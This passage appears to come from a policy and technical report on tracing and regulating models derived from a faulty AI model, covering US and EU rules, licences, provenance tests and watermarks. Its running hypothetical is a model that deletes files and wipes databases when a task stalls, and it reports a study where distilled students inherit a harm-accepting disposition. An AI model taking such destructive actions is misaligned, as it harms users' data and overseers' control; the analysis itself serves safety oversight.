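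For other Chinese developers, the section is weaker than some summaries suggest. It requires the Secretary of Defense only to "consider" guidance excluding models from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea where he finds a national security risk, and contractors have to comply only if he issues it. He can also waive either prohibition case by case, for example for research, testing or essential missions, if he takes steps to limit the risk. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless describes the section as prohibiting systems from those four countries, and Freshfields includes companies based there in the definition of covered AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, a separate provision, section 6604, has the Director of National Intelligence write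 guidelines for removing DeepSeek "or its successors" from intelligence systems.

Senators have proposed a much broader rule in section 1651 of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), it would require the Defense Department to prohibit models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. It would also restrict "derivative models", those substantially derived from the prohibited ones through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. No other American proposal comes as close to a general rule of inheritance. If one of the ten companies had made A, a purchasing officer could no longer clear C and D just by showing that they started from other weights.

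Much would depend on the word "substantially", which, like Mukherjee and Chang's copyright rule, leaves it unclear whether small shares count. A developer whose data set of ten million answers included a hundred from A could argue that its model was not substantially derived from A.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' bills. As of mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Section 1651 was not law, and the two chambers would still have to agree on a common text.

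In October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern". CTB with Zhou Zhou report that the bill also covers software built on those models, so an American company could lose federal customers because of a Chinese model inside its product. Agencies would have to remove any such software they already use, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

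The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause in March 2026. It requires "American AI Systems", which GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* defines as systems "developed and produced in the United States". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft also bars AI components developed by non-US entities, but that it does not clarify when a system counts as developed and produced in the United States. An American fine-tune of a Chinese base model fails the test if the base model's weights count as a component, but might pass if what matters is where the finished system was developed. Neither reading gives an obvious reason to exclude a student model that was trained on a Chinese model's answers but doesn't use its weights.

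Rules based on who made a model also depend on someone knowing who made it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. Officials could find that equipment, but the committees write that a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", with no sign of where it came from. They also say that each of those products carries the original model's behaviour. That claim is more plausible for a lightly fine-tuned copy than for a distant student model.

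### Rules based on how a company got its training material

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would authorise sanctions for distillation. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person making the queries must also have bypassed the owner's access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, the use of many accounts, or a match between the timing of the queries and another model's development. Training that follows the owner's terms does not count as an attack.

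The definition mentions "another AI model", but the penalties fall on companies and people. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Commerce Department publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of individuals and entities. Officials would also vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The vote would extend to affiliates that meet a 50% ownership threshold, so a listed developer could not avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary. The provision covers attacks found after the department completes its first assessment, so earlier distillation would not lead to an Entity List vote. The president could still block the property of companies that the assessment identified as past attackers.

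None of this would restrict a model that an unrelated company had already made from the extracted one. If A's developer went on the Entity List, American suppliers would need a licence to send it advanced chips, but B's developer could keep selling B. For example, Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had been on the Entity List since January 2025, for other reasons, when Hugging Face used its GLM 5.2 model to investigate the July 2026 break-in. The listing limited what Americans could supply to Zhipu, but they could still use a model it had published.

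Blocking a company's property would go further. An American firm that paid a blocked company to run its model would clearly risk violating the block, but the published weights may already be on thousands of other companies' computers. The amendment does not address those copies or the models that their owners have distilled or merged from them.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, since much of it would come from AI companies without independent verification. Both objections would matter more if Congress later extended the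 penalties to descendants. A mistaken listing would then harm developers who had no part in the disputed queries and probably no access to records that could disprove it.

The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, a week after its introduction (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), by a vote of 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, as of October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

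### Orders that name a model

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on two named model families, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The concern was reportedly that users could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and both models were available again on 1 July.

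Mayer Brown's account of the letter includes no provision on derivatives. Even if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5, a letter to Anthropic about Fable would not have restricted K3. The order could prevent developers from training new students on Fable by cutting off access to it, but it would not have affected students already trained.

The letter was also new in ways that make its reach hard to predict. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions, which remain on its website, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeds the government's authority. If "the model" means a set of weights, a fine-tuned copy is at least arguably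 included. A student model with the same hacking abilities might be included too if the term means the capabilities that caused the alarm, though the letter would then cover something nobody had named.

Export law does have a general rule for foreign-made products with American content. Commerce usually keeps control of such a product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. This rule would be difficult to apply to E. Its developer gave A a 30% weight when averaging the models' numbers, but that weight doesn't measure A's share of the product's value. If M supplied nearly everything customers wanted, A's contribution might be worth almost nothing.

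### Licences

Open-weight developers have gone further than legislators in writing rules for descendants. The clearest example is the OpenRAIL licences, which permit free use of a model except for a list of banned uses. The version that Stability AI used for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 defines a derivative to include any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output", and specifically mentions distillation and synthetic data. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to impose the same banned uses on the next user. If A had such a licence, its conditions would also apply to B and E because they derive from A's weights, and to C and D because they derive from its answers.

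However, whether the definition in the licence applies depends partly on what the developer intended, because the transfer must be "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". C's and D's developers wanted an agent like A, so they meet this condition. A developer that used A to write a few thousand arithmetic exercises for an unrelated chatbot probably does not, even if the chatbot picked up one of A's traits by accident.

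Google adopted almost the same definition in its terms for the Gemma open-weight models up to Gemma 3. If a user breaks those terms, Google can terminate their licence, and the user must then delete Gemma and any derivatives. Google dropped these terms for Gemma 4, which it released in 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who pass on the software to keep certain notices and mark the files they have changed, but it does not ban particular uses.

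Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) treats weights and outputs differently. A developer who distributes a model that contains Llama must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". A developer who only trains on Llama's outputs and distributes the result must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were much stricter, banning the use of their outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family. The naming rule records part of the new model's ancestry, which a regulator would otherwise have to reconstruct, but it does not make the model any safer.

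These licences pass on conditions that the developer wrote before release, and they usually let the developer act only against users who break those conditions. If testers discovered years later that A wipes databases, A's developer would have no ground for ending the licence of B's developer, provided B's developer had complied with every term. Stable Diffusion's licence came closer to allowing a recall, because it required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". But that term applied to the original model and did not require anyone to rebuild a fine-tuned or distilled model from the corrected version.

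Licences also depend on an unbroken chain of agreements. If one developer removes the terms and republishes B under another name, the next developer may never learn that the terms existed. The problem is worse for outputs, which often circulate in public data sets with no terms attached. By its terms, OpenRAIL applies to the whole family, but enforcing it against D's developer might be impossible if D's training data passed through three unrelated parties.

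### When a descendant inherits a safety assurance

Some safety rules let a developer rely on one model's good record when it releases another. One example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. It allows this for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment of systemic risks, and the company must know enough about it, including its design and safeguards.

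Suppose that A had passed such an assessment before testers discovered its fault, and that A's developer had also made C. The developer could rely on A's assessment of a given risk for C if three conditions were met. The developer must have no reason to expect that C could cause harm in new ways. C must score no higher than A on quick capability tests, within a small margin of error. And the two models must have no known difference, for instance in their tendencies or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk. The developer could then skip the independent external evaluation of that risk that the Code would otherwise require.

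An outside company would find this much harder. D's developer saw only A's answers, so it would not know enough about A to use it as a reference. Low test scores alone would not be enough either. The condition about tendencies matters because C could be worse than A at every task and still delete files more often.

Under the Code, if A later turned out to be unsafe and lost its status as a reference model, a company that had relied on it would have six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. This is a limited form of inheritance. The company can no longer rely on A's good record and has to show that C itself is safe, but the Code does not presume that C shares A's fault. Six months is a long time if the fault is serious, since C could wipe many databases before the deadline. The rule also covers only the systemic risks that the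 Code addresses, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so a company might argue that it does not cover deleting files when a task stalls.

Companies' own frameworks rely mostly on changes in capability. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic used in 2025, a model needed a comprehensive new assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. The two tests for this were a fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) and six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements since that assessment. A student that was smaller and weaker than its teacher would not have met either test. This is reasonable for a risk that grows with capability, but a student can lose its teacher's refusals without gaining any ability. Anthropic replaced this version in February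 2026 with one that relies on regular risk reports.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires a new review when "deployment conditions" change so much that an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing a model's weights, both of which let outsiders make descendants. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's "High" level of capability. Testing such a descendant before release gives some evidence about the descendants outsiders might make later, but not about every fault they might inherit.

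### How the rules apply to models B to E

The table assumes that DeepSeek made A with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, starting from another company's base model, and that unrelated American companies made the other four models and sell them in Europe. Rows about an export order also assume that the order names A, and rows about a licence assume that A carries it. Section 1532 and the Senate proposal would restrict only defence use.

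| Rule | B (fine-tuned from A) | C (filtered outputs, A's base model) | D (outputs, different base model) | E (30% A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Only if fine-tuning took over $10^{25}$ operations | Only if training took over a third of its base model's operations | Only if training took over a third of its base model's operations | No |
| California and New York laws | No | No | No | No |
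| Section 1532 | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Senate section 1651 (proposed) | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on "substantially" |
| Model Theft Act (proposed) | No | No | No | No |
| Export order naming A | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| OpenRAIL or Gemma 3 terms | Yes | Yes, if its developer is bound | Yes, if its developer is bound | Yes |
| Llama 4 licence | Yes | Naming rule only | Naming rule only | Yes |

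## Prove that one model descends from another

The Senate's proposed rule would restrict C and D only if someone could show that their developers had used A's outputs. A's licence conditions are also hard to enforce if B's developer denies using A and nobody can prove otherwise. An investigator may have the suspect model's training records, or only its weights, or only the ability to prompt it and read its replies. Less access generally means weaker evidence. How the developer made the model matters even more, since a fine-tuned copy is far easier to trace than a student that started from a different base model.

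### Training records

During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short string that changes if anyone alters one bit of the file. If the developer deposits each hash with a third party when it saves the checkpoint, it cannot later pass off a different checkpoint as the original. If an investigator finds that model B's first checkpoint has the same hash as model A's published weights, the investigator has proved that B started from A.

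Matching hashes show only that two files are identical, and a single step of fine-tuning changes a model's hash. The investigator therefore needs the whole series of checkpoints and the data used between them, to rerun parts of the training and check whether each checkpoint leads to the next. For a distilled model, the equivalent records are its training data and the teacher model's request logs. The logs show which answers a customer received, but not whether the customer trained on them.

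Few developers publish records like these. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Developers there can leave the base model field empty, and nobody verifies what they enter, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. Developers can also make honest mistakes in their records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found very strong statistical evidence that the developers of one popular research model had trained it on a different version of its data set from the one named in its documentation.

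### Comparing weights

Before training, the developer fills a model with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because moving a unit along with its connections does not change the model's output. Two models that start from different random numbers are therefore unlikely to develop similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the units but mostly leaves them in place.

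Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. For each layer, the test compares every hidden unit in one model with every unit in the other and finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. If the models are related, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, the matching should look like a random shuffle. The statistic is the Spearman rank correlation,

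$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the position of the unit that matches unit $i$. It equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to 0 for a shuffle. The test converts it to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were unrelated, and combines the p-values from all layers.

The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through training on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The p-values for that pair were unremarkable, between 0.64 and 0.82 in one version of the test, so shared data did not make these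 unrelated models look related. The p-values are exact only if the models have the same architecture and nobody has disguised the weights. A more robust version of the test does not guarantee exact p-values, but it still separated related from unrelated models in the experiments.

"Related" here means that two models share a random start. A, B, C, E, M and A's base model all do, so the test would link C to A just as confidently as it would link B to A. To find out whether a model contains the changes A's own developer made, the investigator has to subtract the base model first. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this for merges by fitting

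$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0),$$

where $y$ is a sample of the suspect's weights, $x_0$ is the same sample from the base model, and the $x_i$ are samples from the possible parents. For E, the fit should give about 0.3 for A and 0.7 for M. B's share of A should be close to 1, and C's should be small, because C's developer never copied A's changes.

This works on real merges. One developer had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30% for three parents, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, it did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The investigator must also list the right candidates. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the fit assigned a 44% share to a grandparent.

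For ordinary parentage, the tool identified the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in its main test, and it produced no false positives in 107 incorrect pairings. That sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 2.8%, even if the pairings were independent. A test with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 107 pairings ($0.972^{107} \approx 0.05$).

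Weight comparisons have already led to public disputes. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The figure meant little without that comparison. Their tool reports such a range with every score. They consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, and they set its thresholds to guard against it.

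### Comparing internal representations

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represent the prompt inside the model. Investigators can compare two models' activations even if the models have different numbers of units or a developer has heavily pruned the weights of one. To do this, they must run both models and read their activations, but an ordinary paid interface does not give access to activations.

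A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The investigator gives the same $m$ prompts to both models and records the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each prompt. The columns cannot be compared directly, because the tenth number in one model has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. CKA instead compares how each model relates the prompts to one another. In its simplest form, $K_X = XX^{\top}$ records how similar the first model's activations are for every pair of prompts, and $K_Y = YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. Then

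$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}},$$

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)}{(m-1)^2},\qquad H = I-\tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up the diagonal of the product, and this sum is large when the two similarity tables agree. CKA runs from 0 to 1. The score is higher if both models represent "wipe the database" and "delete the logs" as close together and "book a flight" as far from both. Reordering a model's units does not change the score.

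*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA on 200 prompts to trace models derived from Llama 2. Derived models had an average similarity of 0.96 to Llama 2, and unrelated models 0.24. Fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, even after training on up to 700 billion more tokens. A model made by merging the weights of three others scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with each of them.

The results for another model, FuseLLM, bear more directly on distillation, because its developers started from Llama 2's weights and trained on the combined probabilities of Llama 2 and two other models. FuseLLM scored 0.9996 with Llama 2 but only 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two. The two lower scores are well above the average for unrelated models, but the paper gives no error rate, so an investigator can't tell what to conclude from them. The paper's three scores for a related model, FuseChat, match those for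 three pruned versions of Llama 2 to four decimal places, so they may be a copying error.

Identifying a model's exact parent is harder than identifying its family. *REEF* mostly compared Llama 2's descendants with models from other families. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran the method with close relatives among the candidates, the correct parent ranked first for 15 of 22 models and in the top three for 21. An investigator could therefore be fairly confident that B belongs to A's family but might mistake A's base model for B's parent.

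### Comparing outputs

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, consider a situation much like the one with A: an audit finds a problem in a model, and an organisation needs to know which of its other models came from it. Their test needs only prompts and replies. It gives both models a set of random, open-ended prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token:

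$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\right],$$

where $f(x_j)$ and $g(x_j)$ are the two models' choices for prompt $x_j$. Since any two competent models agree fairly often, the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated control models. Suppose B agrees with A on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. The difference is about six standard errors, too large to be a sampling accident.

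On more than 600 models, 80 to 90% of true descendants were flagged, and 90 to 95% of the flags were correct. The models were fairly small, with at most 4 billion weights, and most had been only lightly customised. For image generators, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) similarly reports a method that usually traces lightly modified models to their base model, but rarely traces models that were heavily fine-tuned for a new style.

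Comparing outputs can also wrongly identify a model as a descendant. Developers train on many of the same web pages, encyclopaedias, code repositories and public collections of chatbot answers, so unrelated models learn to finish many sentences the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two models that shared no weights with Llama 2, by one standard measure of the distance between next-token probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant if their training data are similar. Control models help only if at least one of them was trained on the same data as the suspected descendant.

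A newer test, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), checks whether a model repeats another's mistakes. The investigator selects multiple-choice questions on which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and on which an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. The score is the proportion of these wrong answers that the suspected descendant repeats. On 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the source's answer to 39, and an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. In 770 comparisons between models, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

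The ancestor's developer can run a stronger test if it recorded the order of its training data. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, so Kuditipudi and colleagues measure the probability the suspect assigns to each of the ancestor's training examples and calculate the rank correlation between those probabilities and the training order. The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1 even for the original model, but it can be detected reliably with enough examples. The test gave p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. If the developer shuffled its data at random, no independent model should show the correlation, however similar its training data. To link B to A specifically, the developer would need the order of A's fine-tuning data, because a test using the base model's training order would also flag C and M. A's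 fine-tuning set is probably much smaller than the base model's training set, which would make the correlation harder to detect.

### Identifying a student's teacher

D has none of A's weights and started from a different random initialisation. Zhu and colleagues count a model like D as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation. The evidence has to come from D's behaviour, which also reflects everything D's base model learned before it was trained on A's answers.

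*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping phrases were an unreliable guide to a student model's teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a determiner followed by two adjectives and a noun, were more informative.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had more success by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each answer $y$ from a possible teacher to a prompt $x$, they calculate

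$$s = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, $S$ is the student and $R$ is the earlier version. A high score means that later training made this teacher's writing more probable. For D, the earlier version would be its base model. If the base model's loss on A's answers was 1.2 and D's is 0.9, A scores 0.3. If another candidate scores 0.1, A is the more likely teacher.

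The researchers trained 24 students and tested the method on the 19 that had improved on their base models. It identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. In a further group of students, whose teacher had answered under highly customised instructions, it identified the correct teacher for only half. It also correctly identified DeepSeek's R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released models. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the true teacher to rank first.

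But these tests assumed that the true teacher was on the list, while an investigator usually has to decide whether any of the candidates taught the student. When Rawat and colleagues set their threshold without using the teacher in question, the method was right in only 46 of 76 cases, and guessing would be right in about half. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. It was also much better at detecting teachers that produce long chains of reasoning. With a threshold set on other students, it detected all 12 students of two such teachers, but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3.

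The investigator also needs the teacher's reasoning. The method never identified R1 as the teacher when the researchers used only R1's final answers. Many companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers, so an outside auditor may be unable to run the test, but the teacher's developer could.

Even a strong match can be misleading, because the candidates may have learned from one another. If A learned from R1's answers, a student of R1 might resemble A even if the student's developer never used A. For this reason, Rawat and colleagues call their findings about disputed models such as QwQ-32B preliminary.

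*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, uses a method that takes more computation because the investigator has to train many models to check one. The investigator trains one group of comparison models on the teacher's answers and another on independent answers to the same questions, then checks which group the suspect model resembles. The two groups separated completely, but the study was small.

Agents like A leave another kind of evidence in the order of their actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by how often they searched, read files, edited and ran tests. A student and its teacher, Claude 3.7, were about half as far apart as other pairs. But models released around the same time were also unusually similar, and the study had only one known teacher-student pair.

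### Watermarks that survive into students

A provider can make its model's outputs easier to trace by watermarking them. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine a "green list" of tokens that the model is made slightly more likely to choose. Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the new model, while unmarked text is hard to trace in realistic conditions. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the student as acquiring a diluted version of the teacher's watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) sets out a test in which the investigator feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and counts how many of its predicted next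 tokens are green, meaning favored by the watermark. If half of all tokens are green, an unrelated model should predict about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations too high.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test, which needs only the suspect's replies. They take a small clean model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make the suspect's text more probable. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and remove the kinds of change that ordinary models also produce. If the suspect learned from the watermarked text, its result should be closest to that of the real key. The p-value is

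$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key}}{1{,}000},$$

so a real key that beats every decoy gives 0.001.

The researchers trained 1,200 students from 24 different starting models. With the easiest watermark to detect, the new test identified 79% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the older test. With the hardest watermark, the new test identified 45% and the older test identified about 1%. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the task.

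This is the best available way to link a student like D to its teacher, and it works for the same reason as the best tests for fine-tuned models. Another developer would almost never reproduce a secret key, random starting weights or a random order of training data by chance. Similar writing or representations, however, can arise from training on the same data.

However, the teacher's provider has to add the watermark before anyone distils the model. Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026, but this does not help identify students trained on earlier ones. In one set of experiments, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training data carried the watermark, so it would probably miss a model whose developer had mixed a few of A's answers into a large data set. Some kinds of later training also weaken the watermark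 signal in a model's replies. A positive result shows that D's developer trained on A's text, but not whether the developer collected it from A or found it in a public data set.

### How many accusations would be wrong

A test with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many models. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 20 descend from A, with a test that catches 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The test will flag 19 of the descendants and about 10 of the other 980 models, so about a third of the 29 flagged models will not be descendants of A.

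At the error rates reported for *Stemma*, the proportion of accusations that are false would be slightly higher, at 36%. For the new watermark test under its easiest setting, it would be about 6%, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce only one false accusation. Nikolić and colleagues report that 90 to 95% of their flags were correct, but that figure would also fall if true descendants were rarer than in their benchmarks.

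A test with a 1% false-positive rate could wrongly flag about 29,000 repositories on a site the size of Hugging Face. If the test's assumptions held, a threshold of $10^{-8}$ would reduce the expected number of false flags to far less than one. Most of the fine-tuned models in Kuditipudi and colleagues' study met that threshold.

Other evidence changes the calculation. Suppose request logs show that D's developer bought 100,000 answers from A, and the regulator judges that there is an even chance it trained on them. If the test that was wrong a third of the time in the screening exercise now flags D, the probability that D descends from A is about 99%:

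$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.99.$$

Running a second test also helps, but less if both tests can mistake shared data for descent.

The acceptable number of false accusations depends on what happens to the accused. A safety regulator could give 300 stalled tasks to each of the 29 flagged models, or 8,700 in all, instead of giving 300,000 to all thousand models. The 10 innocent developers would lose little, and the regulator would miss one descendant. Under Mukherjee and Chang's copyright rule, a model that descends from another is presumed tainted, so the same 10 developers could be sued and have to prove their models' clean history.

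### Descent without the defect

Proof that B descends from A does not prove that B deletes files. Suppose A's base model never deletes anything and A's developer introduced the fault by fine-tuning. The weight test would link A to its base model as strongly as it links B to A, and the CKA between A and its base model would probably be close to 1, even though the base model lacks the fault. Bin Adil and Aamir found a real model whose weights had barely changed during fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of its parent, Llama 2, was 0.9998, so high that their tool misclassified it as a compressed copy. But its developers had trained it to follow instructions, which the Llama 2 base model does poorly.

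CKA has the same limitation because it averages over all the activations the prompts produce. A and B may have nearly identical activations on two hundred general-knowledge questions and still represent a stalled task differently. Checking whether the internal features behind A's fault persist in B requires a separate test.

Failing to prove descent doesn't show that a model is safe, either. If D's developer mixed A's answers into a larger data set and A had no watermark, investigators might never be able to link the two models, even if D had learned from those answers to wipe databases.

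## Assess a student trained on a teacher's answers

D's developer kept every answer it collected from A, including any in which A got stuck and deleted something. If there were enough of those, D may have learned to wipe databases by imitation, and a reviewer could find the examples in its training data. But many developers want a teacher only for its skill at ordinary work, so they send it science problems or coding exercises, and nothing in the answers looks dangerous. A student trained on those answers may still pick up the teacher's bad tendencies along with the skill, or it may gain the skill without the teacher's safeguards.

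### Whether a disposition travels with the skill

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether correct answers to science questions can pass on an attitude to human harm. They trained opposed versions of both Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on 22 unfinished sentences, such as "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. A control version learned neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres.

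The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model running some operation must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher avoided the harm in 56% of scenarios, the original model in 51% and the harm-accepting teacher in 25%. The versions did not differ significantly from the original on tests of knowledge or of willingness to help with harmful requests, so a company that ran only those tests would have had no reason to prefer one teacher to another.

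The teachers then answered science and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen3 teachers. They trained three smaller models on the answers: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

Students often acquired their teacher's disposition along with its skill. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-7B answered 37% of a held-out set of science questions correctly. After learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher, it answered 58% correctly, and after learning from the harm-avoiding one, 56%. Despite these similar scores, the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31% of scenarios, and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher did so in 59%. The table gives this gap in harm avoidance, in percentage points, for all six pairs of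 teacher family and student.

| Teacher family | Gap between the two teachers | Gap between Qwen2.5-7B students | Gap between Ministral-8B students | Gap between Granite-4.1-8B students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 27 | 14 | 6 | Less than 1 |

When the researchers retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the Qwen3 teachers with different random seeds, the gap stayed between 17 and 28 points. Granite comes from a different company than Qwen3 and has a different tokenizer, so the result applies to students like D, which started from weights unrelated to the teacher's.

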